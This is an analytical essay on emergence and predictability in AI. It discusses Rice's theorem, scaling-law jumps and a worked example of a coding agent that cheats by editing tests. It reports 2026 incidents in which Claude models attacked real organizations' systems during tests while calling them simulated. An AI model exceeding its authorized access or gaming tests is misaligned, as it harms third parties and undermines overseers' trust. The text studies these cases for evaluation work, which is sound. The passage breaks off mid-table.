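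Turing attributed many of his own surprises to doing too few calculations. On the observer view, the R pentomino surprises people for the same reason, because they haven't yet done 1,103 steps of arithmetic. Bedau replies that the need to simulate has nothing to do with human weakness. A being with unlimited knowledge and enormous speed would simulate faster than people do, but it would still have to simulate. Simulation would be unnecessary only if a shorter derivation existed, even one that nobody had found.

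*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection by the philosopher Jessica Wilson that a concept defined by what nobody can derive describes knowledge rather than the world. Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, answers that weak emergence is a complex pattern in the small-scale causes themselves. He seems to be right at least that the length of the shortest derivation is a mathematical fact, the same for every observer. But he admits that he knows of no proof that the R pentomino lacks a shortcut, and his evidence is that nobody has found one.

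Even a proof that the pattern has no shortcut would only establish how much computation it takes to predict it. A person who has run the pattern once knows what it will do the second time. Developers can run a finished AI system, but not one they haven't trained yet. If training had no shortcut, the only certain way to learn what a training run produces would be to carry it out, but nobody has shown that training has no shortcut.

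### What the halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out

Some theorems about computer programs prove that certain tasks are impossible. The best known concerns the halting problem. Turing proved that no single program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will stop or run forever on that input.

To prove this, suppose there were such a program, H. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. Bedau applies this result to the Game of Life, which is universal, so no algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will settle down.

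Rice's theorem extends the result from whether a program stops to almost any aspect of its behavior. If some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, then no algorithm can correctly tell for every program whether it has the property. For example, take any program X and build a coding agent that first runs X to the end and then cheats by altering the tests. This agent cheats exactly when X stops. A perfect cheating detector for all possible agents would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

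Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, use Rice's theorem to show that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard of behavior. They conclude that developers should build the desired property into a system's design instead of checking for it afterwards, and should guarantee that the system always stops. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that guaranteeing a system stops makes a single fixed version checkable but doesn't cover the versions it later changes itself into. He proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive a system's next change to itself, and concludes that no algorithm can certify the continued safety of any truly general AI.

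That conclusion goes further than the theorems, at least as a claim about any particular system. The theorems rule out one method that always answers, is always right and works for every program. They leave quite a lot open:

- A method may be right about many programs and answer "don't know" for the rest. Tabatabaei Ghomi adds that scientists can use different methods for different kinds of systems, each covering a broad range of cases.
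- One yes-or-no question about one program always has a correct answer, so either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" gets it right. People may not know which, but the halting problem is not the reason.
- Questions with a time limit are answerable. To learn whether an agent will cheat in its next thousand steps, someone can run an exact copy for a thousand steps. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each word, so its next word is computable too.
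- Statistics are available even where individual predictions aren't. Bedau notes that people usually can't tell whether a random Game of Life pattern will soon produce a glider without running it. Yet they can run many random patterns and measure the proportion that do, quite accurately.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts part of this. He notes that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to facts about a program's structure, such as its size. He also notes that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, so the obstacle for such a system is again the amount of computation required, which is impractical in the worst case.

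A defender of the observer view can also reply that D is surprising only to H, since anyone who can see H's answer knows exactly what D will do. The proof shows that every predictor fails on some program. Someone who wants to argue that a given AI system is unpredictable in itself needs the stronger claim that there is a single program on which every predictor fails, and this doesn't follow from the theorem.

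### Coarser questions about irreducible systems

Even if there is no shortcut for predicting a system's exact state, there may be one for predicting a less detailed description of it. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested this on all 256 elementary cellular automaton rules in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They grouped neighboring cells into blocks, discarded some of the detail in each block, and searched for a new rule that would correctly predict the blocks.

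The cellular automaton Rule 146 produces a complex, seemingly random pattern. It makes a cell black only if all three cells above were black, or if the only black one was an outer cell. Under this rule, three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row, so long black stretches lose one cell at each end at every step. If we group the cells in threes and count a block as black only when all its cells are black, then after three steps a block is black only if it and both its neighbors were black before. This is Rule 128, one of the simplest rules. An observer can use it to predict when each large black region will disappear, without following the rest of the pattern.

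Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarser descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 30 was among the 16 failures, and they didn't know whether this was due to limited computing power or something deeper. A coarser description can also be correct but not very useful. The simplest one they found for Rule 110, which is universal, predicts only that a particular five-cell combination will never appear after the start.

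Tabatabaei Ghomi uses results like these to argue against basing emergence on irreducibility. He examines several precise definitions of irreducibility and argues that each guarantees unpredictability only if predictions must cover all cases at once, extend over unlimited time or be perfectly precise. No science meets those standards, and weather forecasters don't try to. If a defender of weak emergence insists on perfect prediction, nearly everything in nature counts as unpredictable, but if good approximate prediction is enough, irreducibility no longer rules it out.

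This seems correct as an objection to a guarantee, but it doesn't show that any particular system can be approximated well. There may be no way to predict Rule 30's middle column that is more accurate than random guessing and takes less computation than calculating it exactly. For a neural network, nobody knows in advance which questions have approximate answers that take little computation, so researchers have to find out one question at a time.

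### Predicting a better player

Another argument rests on differences in intelligence rather than the amount of computation. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge observed that authors can't convincingly write characters much more intelligent than themselves. Yudkowsky's point about Kasparov has the same basis, since anyone who could predict all of a stronger player's moves could play just as well.

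Predicting that a player will win can be much easier than predicting the player's moves. Suppose a club player watches a grandmaster play a beginner and can narrow each of the grandmaster's moves down to four equally likely candidates. Each move then carries two bits of surprisal, and a game of 40 moves carries 80. If the club player gives the grandmaster a 99% chance of winning, the win carries about 0.015 bits.

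Skill also makes some moves easier to predict. A player choosing at random among 30 legal moves would produce 4.9 bits of surprisal per move, more than twice as much as the grandmaster. The club player can be fairly sure that the grandmaster won't give away a queen for nothing. The choice among good moves remains uncertain because the club player can't tell which is best.

Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment to distinguish this from ordinary randomness. Suppose a computer picks its moves at random from the club player's four candidates. Each move is exactly as hard to predict as the grandmaster's, so the surprisal of individual moves would not distinguish the two opponents. But the computer will play much worse, because it often picks a candidate that the grandmaster would have rejected. The club player would therefore be less confident about the result.

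But to predict the win, an observer has to know what counts as winning for the player. The boat-race researchers correctly expected a high score but wrongly assumed that the player would finish the race. Similarly, a developer who rewards a coding agent for passing tests can be more confident that the tests will pass as the agent improves, but not more confident about how the agent will pass them, which could include cheating. Greater skill makes the rewarded result easier to predict and may make everything else harder to predict, including what a safety evaluator most wants to know.

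Defenders of the observer view reply that a stronger grandmaster might predict the same moves quite well. A chess program's owner can predict all its moves by running an identical copy, though the owner and the copy together then play as well as the program. The impossibility that Vinge's argument shows therefore depends on both the predictor and the player. The argument rules out perfect prediction by anyone who couldn't match the player's moves by any available means, but it leaves room for useful partial forecasts. A weaker player with a week to think about each move might predict much better than one with a minute.

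### Emergence without an observer

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) want to reserve the word "emergent" for a property a system has whether or not anyone expected it. They require a new, more compressed description of the system that still predicts what it does. If "emergent" only meant "unexpected", calling an ability emergent would describe an observer's state of mind.

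The standard example for this view is a fluid. In principle, someone could describe flowing water by tracking the position and momentum of each molecule, but fluid dynamics predicts the flow from a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure. This compressed description works because of how the molecules behave together. The flow is still emergent even though physicists no longer find it surprising, and the change from molecules to fluid needn't be abrupt.

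Beyond this minimum, Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and hold that the term typically applies when at least some of them are met:

1. Scaling: adding more parts of a general kind produces a new internal organization that has a simpler description.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly or abruptly, as water does when it freezes, and its new organization allows a new description.
3. Compression: the system forms compressed representations inside itself and uses them to become more accurate or efficient.
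4. Novel bases: the system finds a new internal "alphabet" in which to encode regularities.
5. Generalization: the system can use what it acquired on one task to succeed at different ones.

The paper also distinguishes two sources of complex behavior. In "knowledge-out" emergence, complex behavior comes from simple parts that follow simple rules. Quartz produces a voltage under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms combine, and nobody designed or trained the atoms to do it. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system takes in much of the structure of a complex environment, as brains, economies and language models do. A flock of birds is another example, since evolution shaped the birds' tendencies to keep their distance, match direction and stay together.

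This distinction raises the standard of evidence for AI. Quartz can do things its atoms can't do alone, and no one could have taught it to. But training on a huge amount of text may have programmed arithmetic into a language model piece by piece. Krakauer and colleagues therefore hold that test results aren't enough to establish emergence in a language model, and that researchers have to look for a new organization inside the network.

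A sudden improvement isn't enough to show emergence either, even leaving aside the dispute over whether such jumps are real or come from how researchers measure ability. An ordinary program may fail completely until a programmer adds the last loop and then work perfectly, though nothing has emerged. How unexpected an ability seems also depends on the observer's view of language. Someone who believes that written text describes most of the world will be less surprised when a system trained on text learns about the world.

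The best-known candidate for meeting the compression condition is OthelloGPT. Researchers trained this network only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, yet it formed an internal representation of the board. Another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", meaning a collection of separate rules of thumb. Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the network uses the representation to choose legal moves, and they judge the evidence for emergent abilities in language models incomplete in every case they review.

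McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, also separates emergence from surprise, but defines emergence differently. He calls a property emergent if the whole system has it and the individual parts don't, as water is wet and a single molecule isn't. He calls this "novelty", whether or not anyone has seen the property before. He lists unpredictability among the subjective characteristics that people associate with emergence, and notes that nobody has shown it to be necessary or sufficient for emergence.

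Defenders of the observer view can accept most of this, since they also hold that unexpectedness is a fact about people. They might add that a compressed description also depends on an observer, because somebody chooses which details to drop. Israeli and Goldenfeld concede that what counts as redundant information depends on that choice. But once an observer has chosen to group Rule 146's cells in threes, whether Rule 128 predicts the blocks is a fact about the system.

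Krakauer and colleagues cite Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, in support of their criterion. They treat the result that counts against basing emergence on irreducibility as a model case of emergence. Bedau's definition rules out any shortcut from the small-scale rules, while theirs requires a shortcut at the large scale. Thorén and Gerlee, in *Weak Emergence and Complexity*, worry that large-scale generalizations are the kind of shortcut Bedau excludes, which might leave his concept covering little beyond chaotic systems. Bedau could answer that people find such generalizations, like the proportion of patterns that produce gliders, by running many simulations rather than by deriving them from the rules. Still, two people can call the same system emergent and mean nearly opposite things about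 how easy it is to predict.

According to Krakauer and colleagues, emergence makes a system easier to predict, because a short description can replace a mass of detail. It therefore doesn't show that prediction is impossible or difficult. Forecasters should worry about systems in which emergence hasn't happened and no such description exists. Language models may be like this. Krakauer and colleagues quote researchers at the AI company Anthropic who found that even in simple contexts, a faithful description of a model's mechanisms apparently needed an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". A shorter description may exist, as it may for Rule 30, but until someone finds it, a developer who wants to know what such a system will do has little choice but to run it.

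## The view that surprise is a relation between a system and a limited predictor

A person can know a system's design completely and still not see what it will do. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère (1999), in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, built a test around this situation. They wrote for researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike behavior in programs and robots, and who in their opinion called too many things emergent. A system passes the test if it meets three conditions:

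1. Design: the designer built the system by describing local interactions between its parts in one language.
2. Observation: the observer knows this design fully, but describes the overall behavior of the running system in a different language.
3. Surprise: the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

One of their examples is a simulated ant on a grid of black and white cells. When the ant lands on a black cell, it paints it white and turns left, and when it lands on a white cell, it paints it black and turns right. After thousands of moves, it starts to build a "highway", a repeating strip of fixed width that goes on indefinitely. The ant passes the test because the rules describe only single moves, and even people who know them well don't expect a highway. A robot that avoids obstacles and seeks out walls will end up following walls,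 but it fails the test because anyone who knows the two simpler behaviors can easily work out the result.

People are easily surprised, so a moment's amazement proves little. Ronald and colleagues therefore consider how "evanescent" the surprise is, meaning how easily the observer can get from the design to the behavior. Simulated flocks of birds passed this test in 1987, when they were new. Arguably they no longer do, because so many computer animators have used the technique since. The birds' three steering rules haven't changed, so the observers must have. But to explain why the wall-following robot was never hard to understand, we have to look at the robot rather than its observers.

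### Three grades of surprise

Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, apply the test to neural networks that classify patterns such as handwritten letters. The networks pass because an observer who knows every weight and connection may still be unable to explain fully how they handle new patterns, or to predict their answers without doing the exact computation.

They then distinguish three grades of surprise, using invented engineering jobs. In the mildest case, an engineer paints lines on an office floor for a mail cart to follow. The engineer can predict the cart's route from geometry and experience, and so should feel no surprise, or "unsurprise". The company president then wants a robot to clear up garbage at night. The engineer produces one by simulated evolution, and in tests it picks up 72% of the items. The engineer can't explain this success in terms of sensors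 and motors, and would have to evolve the robot again for a different office. But anyone who uses such a method expects not to understand the result, so Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise" and compare it to planning your own surprise party.

"Surprising surprise" means being completely taken aback. For example, Ronald and Sipper, in *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, imagine a face-recognition scanner that identifies 98.5% of faces in the laboratory but only 2.3% on its first day at city hall, where the lighting is different.

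Surprisal distinguishes the robot from the scanner quite well. If an engineer forecasts a 72% chance that the robot will pick up each item, the expected surprisal is 0.86 bits per item, all of which is entropy for someone who knows only the rate. If an engineer forecasts 98.5% for the scanner, the expected surprisal is 5.92 bits per face at city hall, of which only 0.16 bits are entropy and the rest comes from error in the forecast.

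The robot's engineer can predict the rate without being able to explain it, a difference that matters to Ronald and Sipper but that these figures leave out. Their test is about explanation, and it relies on an observer reporting amazement, which is hard to compare between people. A measure of predictability needs to replace amazement with a score, and "easy" and "strenuous" with a stated budget.

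### Predictability on a fixed budget

Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, supply both. They point out that some phenomena look unpredictable until a new method or more thought reveals a pattern, so predictability depends on how powerful the predictors are. They therefore fix a family of predictors, F_b, limited by a budget b of resources such as data, computing time and memory. For a system that keeps no memory between tasks, the definition is:

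unpredictability = min over p̂ in F_b of E[S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)]

Here i is the task, s the AI system and u the user. V is the result that matters, such as whether a car arrives safely, and p̂ gives the predictor's probabilities for it. The actual result is v. S is a proper scoring rule, a way of grading probability forecasts that rewards stating one's true probabilities, and in this version low scores are good. E takes the average over the tasks, systems, users and results that occur. The minimum then selects the predictor in the family with the best average score. (A longer version adds the history of the system and how far ahead the forecast looks.)

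Their main illustration is six self-driving cars, A to F, with the same average success rate, 62.5%, over roads that vary in how winding and how foggy they are. If each trip either succeeds or fails, someone who knows only the average has an expected surprisal of 0.95 bits per trip for every car.

The cars differ in how predictable they are once the predictor can use the conditions. Suppose the family consists of logistic functions, which turn a weighted sum of features into a probability between 0 and 1. A predictor that uses one feature can forecast car A's trips well from how winding the road is, and car B's from the fog. Cars C and D require both features. Cars E and F remain hard to predict even with both, and the predictor would need a more complicated kind of function, if there is any pattern to find.

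A passenger would prefer car A to car E, because they could stay at home when the road is too winding for it. But predictability alone doesn't make a system good. Zhou and colleagues note that a car that failed on every trip would have zero unpredictability, so they want developers to weigh predictability against success.

Unpredictability can come from a predictor's limits or from real chance. If a process is deterministic and the family of predictors contains every computable function, unpredictability is zero, although finding the perfect predictor may take an impractical amount of computation. If a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time by chance, no amount of computation helps, and the best possible forecast still leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty per toss.

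### Information that a limited observer can use

If the score is surprisal, this definition matches one from information theory. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the V-entropy of an outcome Y, given information X, as the lowest expected surprisal that any predictor f in a family V can reach:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

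"Inf" is the minimum, or the value that the predictors approach if none reaches it. When the family contains every possible predictor, V-entropy equals ordinary entropy. Removing predictors from the family can raise V-entropy but never lower it.

One example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an enemy. In standard information theory, the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, since somebody with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. An analyst without that power can use almost none of that information. Decryption adds no information in the standard sense, but it makes the plans much easier to predict.

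*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) gives a more extreme case. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string of binary digits. By definition, no efficient algorithm without the seed can distinguish a good generator's output from true randomness, or guess the next digit, noticeably better than chance. Researchers conjecture that such generators exist but have not proved it. If they do, each digit carries a full bit of surprisal for every efficient observer without the seed, and none for someone who has it.

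Finzi and colleagues also separate what an observer with limited computation can learn from what remains random to that observer. They call the learnable part epiplexity. One rough way to estimate it is to train a network on the data and plot its prediction error as it falls during training. The area between this curve and its final level indicates how much structure the network has learned. In the Game of Life, for example, an observer without enough computing power to simulate every cell can still learn what gliders look like and how they move. The simulated flocks probably became less surprising because they too had structure that people could learn.

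### Systems that keep surprising people who learn

Some systems go on surprising observers who study them. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call such systems open-ended and define them relative to an observer. The system produces a sequence of "artifacts", which could be designs, game strategies or discoveries. The observer has seen everything up to time t and forecasts the artifact that will appear at a later time T, with an error of ℓ(t, T). The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

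- Novel: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnable: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In other words, an observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict later on, though watching for longer would make any given artifact easier to predict. "Novel" here requires artifacts to become harder to predict, so its meaning is closer to "surprising" than to "different from the past."

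Suppose a program designs aircraft. The designs may be novel to a mouse, but it can't learn from them. A student of aerospace engineering finds them novel and learnable, so the program is open-ended for the student. An alien with vast knowledge of aircraft would understand every design and find none of them new. Television static isn't open-ended for any observer, because it gets no harder to predict once the observer has learned that it is uniform noise. If someone keeps switching to a channel with a new random pattern of noise, each channel is new to the observer, but the earlier ones don't help predict the next.

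Hughes and colleagues consider AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, open-ended for human players. It beat experts while making moves they thought unlikely. Players have improved their results against it by studying its games, but it kept finding strategies that beat them.

Open-endedness can end because of a limit in the system or in the observer. An agent called AdA learned to solve tasks in a simulated world and kept showing new abilities for about a month of training. Then the novelty leveled off, because the tasks weren't rich enough and the agent's network wasn't large enough. Hughes and colleagues contrast this limit in the system with the limited memory of a person who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles. At some point the reader starts to forget earlier articles, and someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will learn little from an article on the chain rule. A definition that referred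 only to the system or only to the observer would miss one of these cases.

### Splitting expected surprisal in three

The earlier split of expected surprisal into entropy and the observer's error does not distinguish avoidable error from error that nobody in the observer's position could have avoided. A fixed budget makes it possible to separate the two.

Let p be the true probabilities given some stated information, q the observer's forecast, and q* the forecast of the best feasible predictor, meaning the best one that somebody could produce with the same information and resources. Write L(q) for the expected surprisal of forecast q, calculated as before. Adding and subtracting L(p) and L(q*) changes nothing, so:

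L(q) = L(p) + [L(q*) − L(p)] + [L(q) − L(q*)]

L(p) is the entropy. L(q*) − L(p) is the best feasible predictor's remaining error, which is never negative. L(q) − L(q*) is the avoidable surprise.

V-entropy covers only the first two parts, since it describes the best predictor in a family rather than the one somebody actually uses. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives the example of two systems with the same one bit of usable information, where one makes no classification errors and the other is wrong half the time.

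Now suppose that the observer of the coding agent doesn't have the developer's log, but does have a free afternoon and some published results on similar agents. The best method anyone could apply to this evidence gives a 5% chance of cheating on a run. The observer still says 1% and the true rate is still 8%, so the entropy is 0.402 bits per run and the observer's expected surprisal is 0.545, as before. The best feasible predictor comes in between:

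0.08 × 4.32 + 0.92 × 0.074 = 0.414 bits per run

That leaves 0.012 bits of remaining error and 0.131 bits of avoidable surprise. A forecast of 5% would therefore have removed more than nine-tenths of the observer's error, despite being well short of 8%. Surprisal rises so steeply as a forecast approaches zero that moving away from 1% matters much more than getting the rate exactly right.

A predictor that always outputs 8% takes almost no computation to run. If the budget limited only that computation, every family would include this predictor, and the observer's whole error would count as avoidable. But someone without the log had no reason to choose that number. The budget therefore has to cover finding a predictor as well as running it, as it does for Zhou and colleagues, whose budget limits the resources for training. A person who guessed 8% by luck would then have an avoidable surprise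 of −0.012 bits, because they beat the best feasible predictor, but they couldn't count on doing it again.

In practice, nobody knows the best feasible predictor, only the best one found so far, so any measurement of avoidable surprise is a minimum. If someone later makes a better forecast from the same evidence in the same amount of time, then some of the error that looked unavoidable was avoidable.

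### What counts as given

The earlier calculations for this agent gave a different entropy each time the forecaster had more information. The table below adds the forecaster's budget to those calculations. The observer gives a probability of 1% on every run and has a total expected surprisal of 0.545 bits throughout.

| What a forecaster could use | Best feasible forecast | Entropy | Remaining error | Avoidable surprise |
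|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published results on similar agents | 5% | 0.402 | 0.012 | 0.131 |
| The cheating rate in the developer's log | 8% | 0.402 | 0 | 0.143 |
| The log, and which tasks allow test editing | 80% or 0% | 0.072 | 0 | 0.473 |
| Published results, plus weights and seeds but no means of running a copy | 5% | 0 | 0.414 | 0.131 |
| Weights and seeds, and a machine to run a copy | 100% or 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.545 |

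The fourth row is the most useful for the dispute about where surprise lies. Conditioning on the weights and seeds reduces the entropy to zero, but a forecaster who can't run the program should still say 5%. When nobody can use the added information, what was counted as entropy is counted as remaining error instead, and the avoidable surprise stays at 0.131 bits. A developer can therefore work out how much better they could have done without settling whether the agent is "really" random.

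Abbott, Calude and Svozil (2015), in *A Non-Probabilistic Model of Relativised Predictability in Physics*, define predictability relative to a set of measuring devices. An experiment is predictable if some algorithm, using one of these devices, can make any number of correct predictions without ever making a wrong one, though it may sometimes decline to answer. One example is a simple chaotic system whose rule involves no chance. It starts with an endless string of zeros and ones and deletes the first digit at every step. After k steps, the first digit is digit k + 1 of the original string, so whether an observer can predict it depends on whether their device can read that far.

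Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, argues that randomness is a special case of unpredictability. His definition makes prediction relative to both a theory and a particular predicting agent, as *On the unpredictability of individual quantum measurement outcomes* (2014) explains. On that account, a question about a system's entropy is incomplete unless it specifies who is predicting the system and on what basis.

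### The 2026 cybersecurity tests

Several surprises in 2026 involved mistaken beliefs about both the tests and the AI systems being tested. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during testing. Anthropic's longer assessment in September added a fourth incident. In each test, a model had to find secret information by attacking a fictional target. The model was told there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

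The evaluators were wrong about the network, and they also failed to foresee what the models would do if it was open. These errors can be separated, because the probability that both things happen is the probability that the network is open times the probability that the model goes ahead when it is. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum:

−log₂ P(open and goes ahead) = −log₂ P(open) − log₂ P(goes ahead | open)

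Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evaluator had assigned a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the network being open and, if it was open, 1 in 20 to the model attacking a real system through it. The incident would then carry 14.3 bits of surprisal, 10.0 from the open network and 4.3 from the model's behavior. If the evaluator had checked the connection beforehand, only the 4.3 bits would have remained.

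The surprise about the network looks almost entirely avoidable. The connection was already either open or closed before the exercise began, and someone could have tested it then. Finding out afterwards took much more work. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the ones containing the fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million found no further cases as serious.

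During the incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation. When Anthropic later showed other copies of the same model each piece of evidence on its own, they judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. At the time, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. It described 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question in the rest. If we treat the model as an observer, this is a very direct measurement of avoidable error, because the better predictor was the same model looking at the same evidence. But the figures are shares of labels, not probabilities, so they can't be converted into bits.

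Better recognition that the environment was real might not have stopped the model. At one point in the transcript, adding signs that the environment was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when told outright that a system was on the public internet. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company and assumed it had permission.

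A separate case helps show what the models themselves contributed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own test, and the model still took unauthorized actions. The evaluators knew about the connection, so any surprise they felt must have come from something else.

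It is harder to say how much of the surprise about the models' behavior was avoidable. Anthropic had already reported milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models. In Anthropic's simulation of the situation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An evaluator who had run such a test before release would almost certainly have found the problem. But the rates are probably inflated, because the automated tester tries to provoke bad behavior and because a model that concludes it is in a simulation is correct in this case.

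Some of this surprise was probably avoidable, though nobody can yet measure how much. Nobody at Anthropic had thought to test a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the rules. The company had also trained an alternative version of Mythos 5 with extra tasks meant to teach it appropriate limits, and it now considers leaving those tasks out of the released version a mistake. The released version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs, so a forecaster with only those results could hardly have told the decline from chance.

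In one of the incidents, an unreleased research model recognized that it was attacking a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point for up to ten more actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays, so the good outcome seems to have been partly luck. Even an observer who knew that rate exactly would have found the stop surprising, with a surprisal of 4.2 bits.

In July, Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to operational failures, largely because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew this explanation and said that it should not have relied on the models' statements alone. The July explanation attributed nearly all of the surprise to the test setup, so a developer who accepted it might have fixed the network and left the models unchanged.

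### Whether this is the observer view renamed

A defender of the observer view may object that calling surprise a relation between a system and a predictor might only restate their own view, since information, budget and method all belong to the predictor.

The six cars are a good answer to this. The same predictor, with one feature and a logistic function, can easily predict car A's trips but not car E's. The defender can again reply that a better predictor might manage car E too. That may be true, but it matters how much better the predictor would have to be. The extra data or computation that car E requires is a fact about the car and the family of predictors, and it would be the same if nobody had ever tried to forecast the car's trips or been surprised by one.

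Aaronson (2013) considers the same objection in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, an essay on free will. He calls a system predictable if some physically possible technology would let an outsider learn enough about it, without destroying it, to calculate reliable probabilities for what it will do. The technology need not exist, just as physicists can ask whether information could get from one place to another without asking whether a phone line connects them. Abbott and colleagues similarly allow every possible measuring device, so their notion of unpredictability doesn't depend on anyone's equipment.

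Aaronson also has an argument that counts against the observer view. Determinists can always add hidden facts to the present state of the world until it fixes the future. He compares this to saying that all events are written in an encyclopedia that only God can read. Such a claim is weak because no discovery could refute it. The observer view similarly assumes that, for every surprise, some possible observer would have predicted it. Limiting the observer to a budget makes the assumption testable, because someone can try to build the predictor.

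The observer view then becomes the special case in the last row of the table, where the forecaster has all the information and enough computing power to use it. Measured against that forecaster, all surprise about a program with fixed seeds is avoidable, but this measure is useless for judging people. Realistic limits on the forecaster supply the standard of care that the observer view lacked. Of the two developers who forecast a 1% chance of cheating, one had no log and the other had a log they hadn't opened. With unlimited resources, both have 0.545 bits of avoidable surprise per run. With realistic resources, and assuming that 1% was the best forecast the records of earlier agents could support, the developer without a log has none and the one with the unopened log has 0.143 bits.

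Part of the objection still holds, because someone has to choose the budget. A company could claim to have so few resources that none of its surprises would count as avoidable. Hughes and colleagues face a similar problem with open-endedness, and they require observers to fix their measure of error before knowing anything about the system. The same rule would make sense for budgets. When harm leads to a legal claim, Zhou and colleagues would ask whether it was predictable "by any available and conceivable diligent method", regardless of what the designers foresaw. The company would then no longer choose the budget, but a court would still have to decide how much effort diligence requires.

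## Whether sudden jumps in ability lie in the systems or in the measurements

Some language models seem to gain an ability all at once when developers make them larger. AI researchers have argued for years about whether these jumps are real, and the argument is a good test of the three views because each leads to a different expectation. If surprise belongs to the observer, a better measurement or forecasting method should remove it. If some systems are surprising in themselves, the jump should survive every reasonable measurement, and nobody should have been able to foresee it. If surprise is a relation between system and observer, whether the jump is surprising should depend on the evidence and computing power a forecaster had before the larger system existed.

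### Predictable averages and unpredictable abilities

Scaling laws predict a language model's training loss very well. The loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compare model size, data and training time to the ingredients of a chemical reaction. If developers increase all three together, the loss falls along a power law, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The fit is close over several orders of magnitude.

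Individual abilities can behave quite differently. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 in several sizes, measured by the number of weights, or parameters. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%.

Ganguli and colleagues give two more examples, both less striking. Versions of DeepMind's language model Gopher with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30% on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on which guessing scores 25%. The version with 280 billion scored 60%. But that version is almost fifty times larger, and any improvement can look abrupt when the sizes in between are left out. In the other example, the share of a Google model's programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model doubled in size, after barely changing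 over the previous hundredfold increase.

A language model's loss, which is its average error across all the text it predicts, can fall smoothly even when the model gains an ability suddenly, because any one task is a tiny part of that text. Suppose that one token in a million in the training text completes a three-digit sum. If the model's error on those tokens fell from several bits to zero, its loss would fall by only a few millionths of a bit, and nobody looking at the loss would notice that the model had learned to add.

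Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) named these abilities "emergent". Their definition, quoted in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), requires that larger models have the ability and smaller ones lack it, and that nobody would have directly predicted it by extrapolating a scaling law from small models. Wei later listed 137 examples.

In Wei's definition, the difference between models is a fact about the systems, but the condition about prediction concerns a forecaster who uses one particular method. An ability could stop being emergent without any change in the models if somebody found a better way to extrapolate. Krakauer and colleagues avoid this by tying emergence to a compressed description of the system, but most researchers in the dispute use Wei's definition.

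### How exact scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the researcher's metric, the rule for scoring answers. Suppose that a model's loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly as its number of parameters N grows:

loss per token = (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative

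The chance of getting a token right is then e^(−loss), which rises smoothly toward 1. Now suppose the researcher gives credit only when all n tokens of an answer are right, and that errors on different tokens are independent. The chance of full credit is

exact match = (accuracy per token)ⁿ

For a ten-token answer, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact match | Surprisal of a fully correct answer |
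|---|---|---|---|
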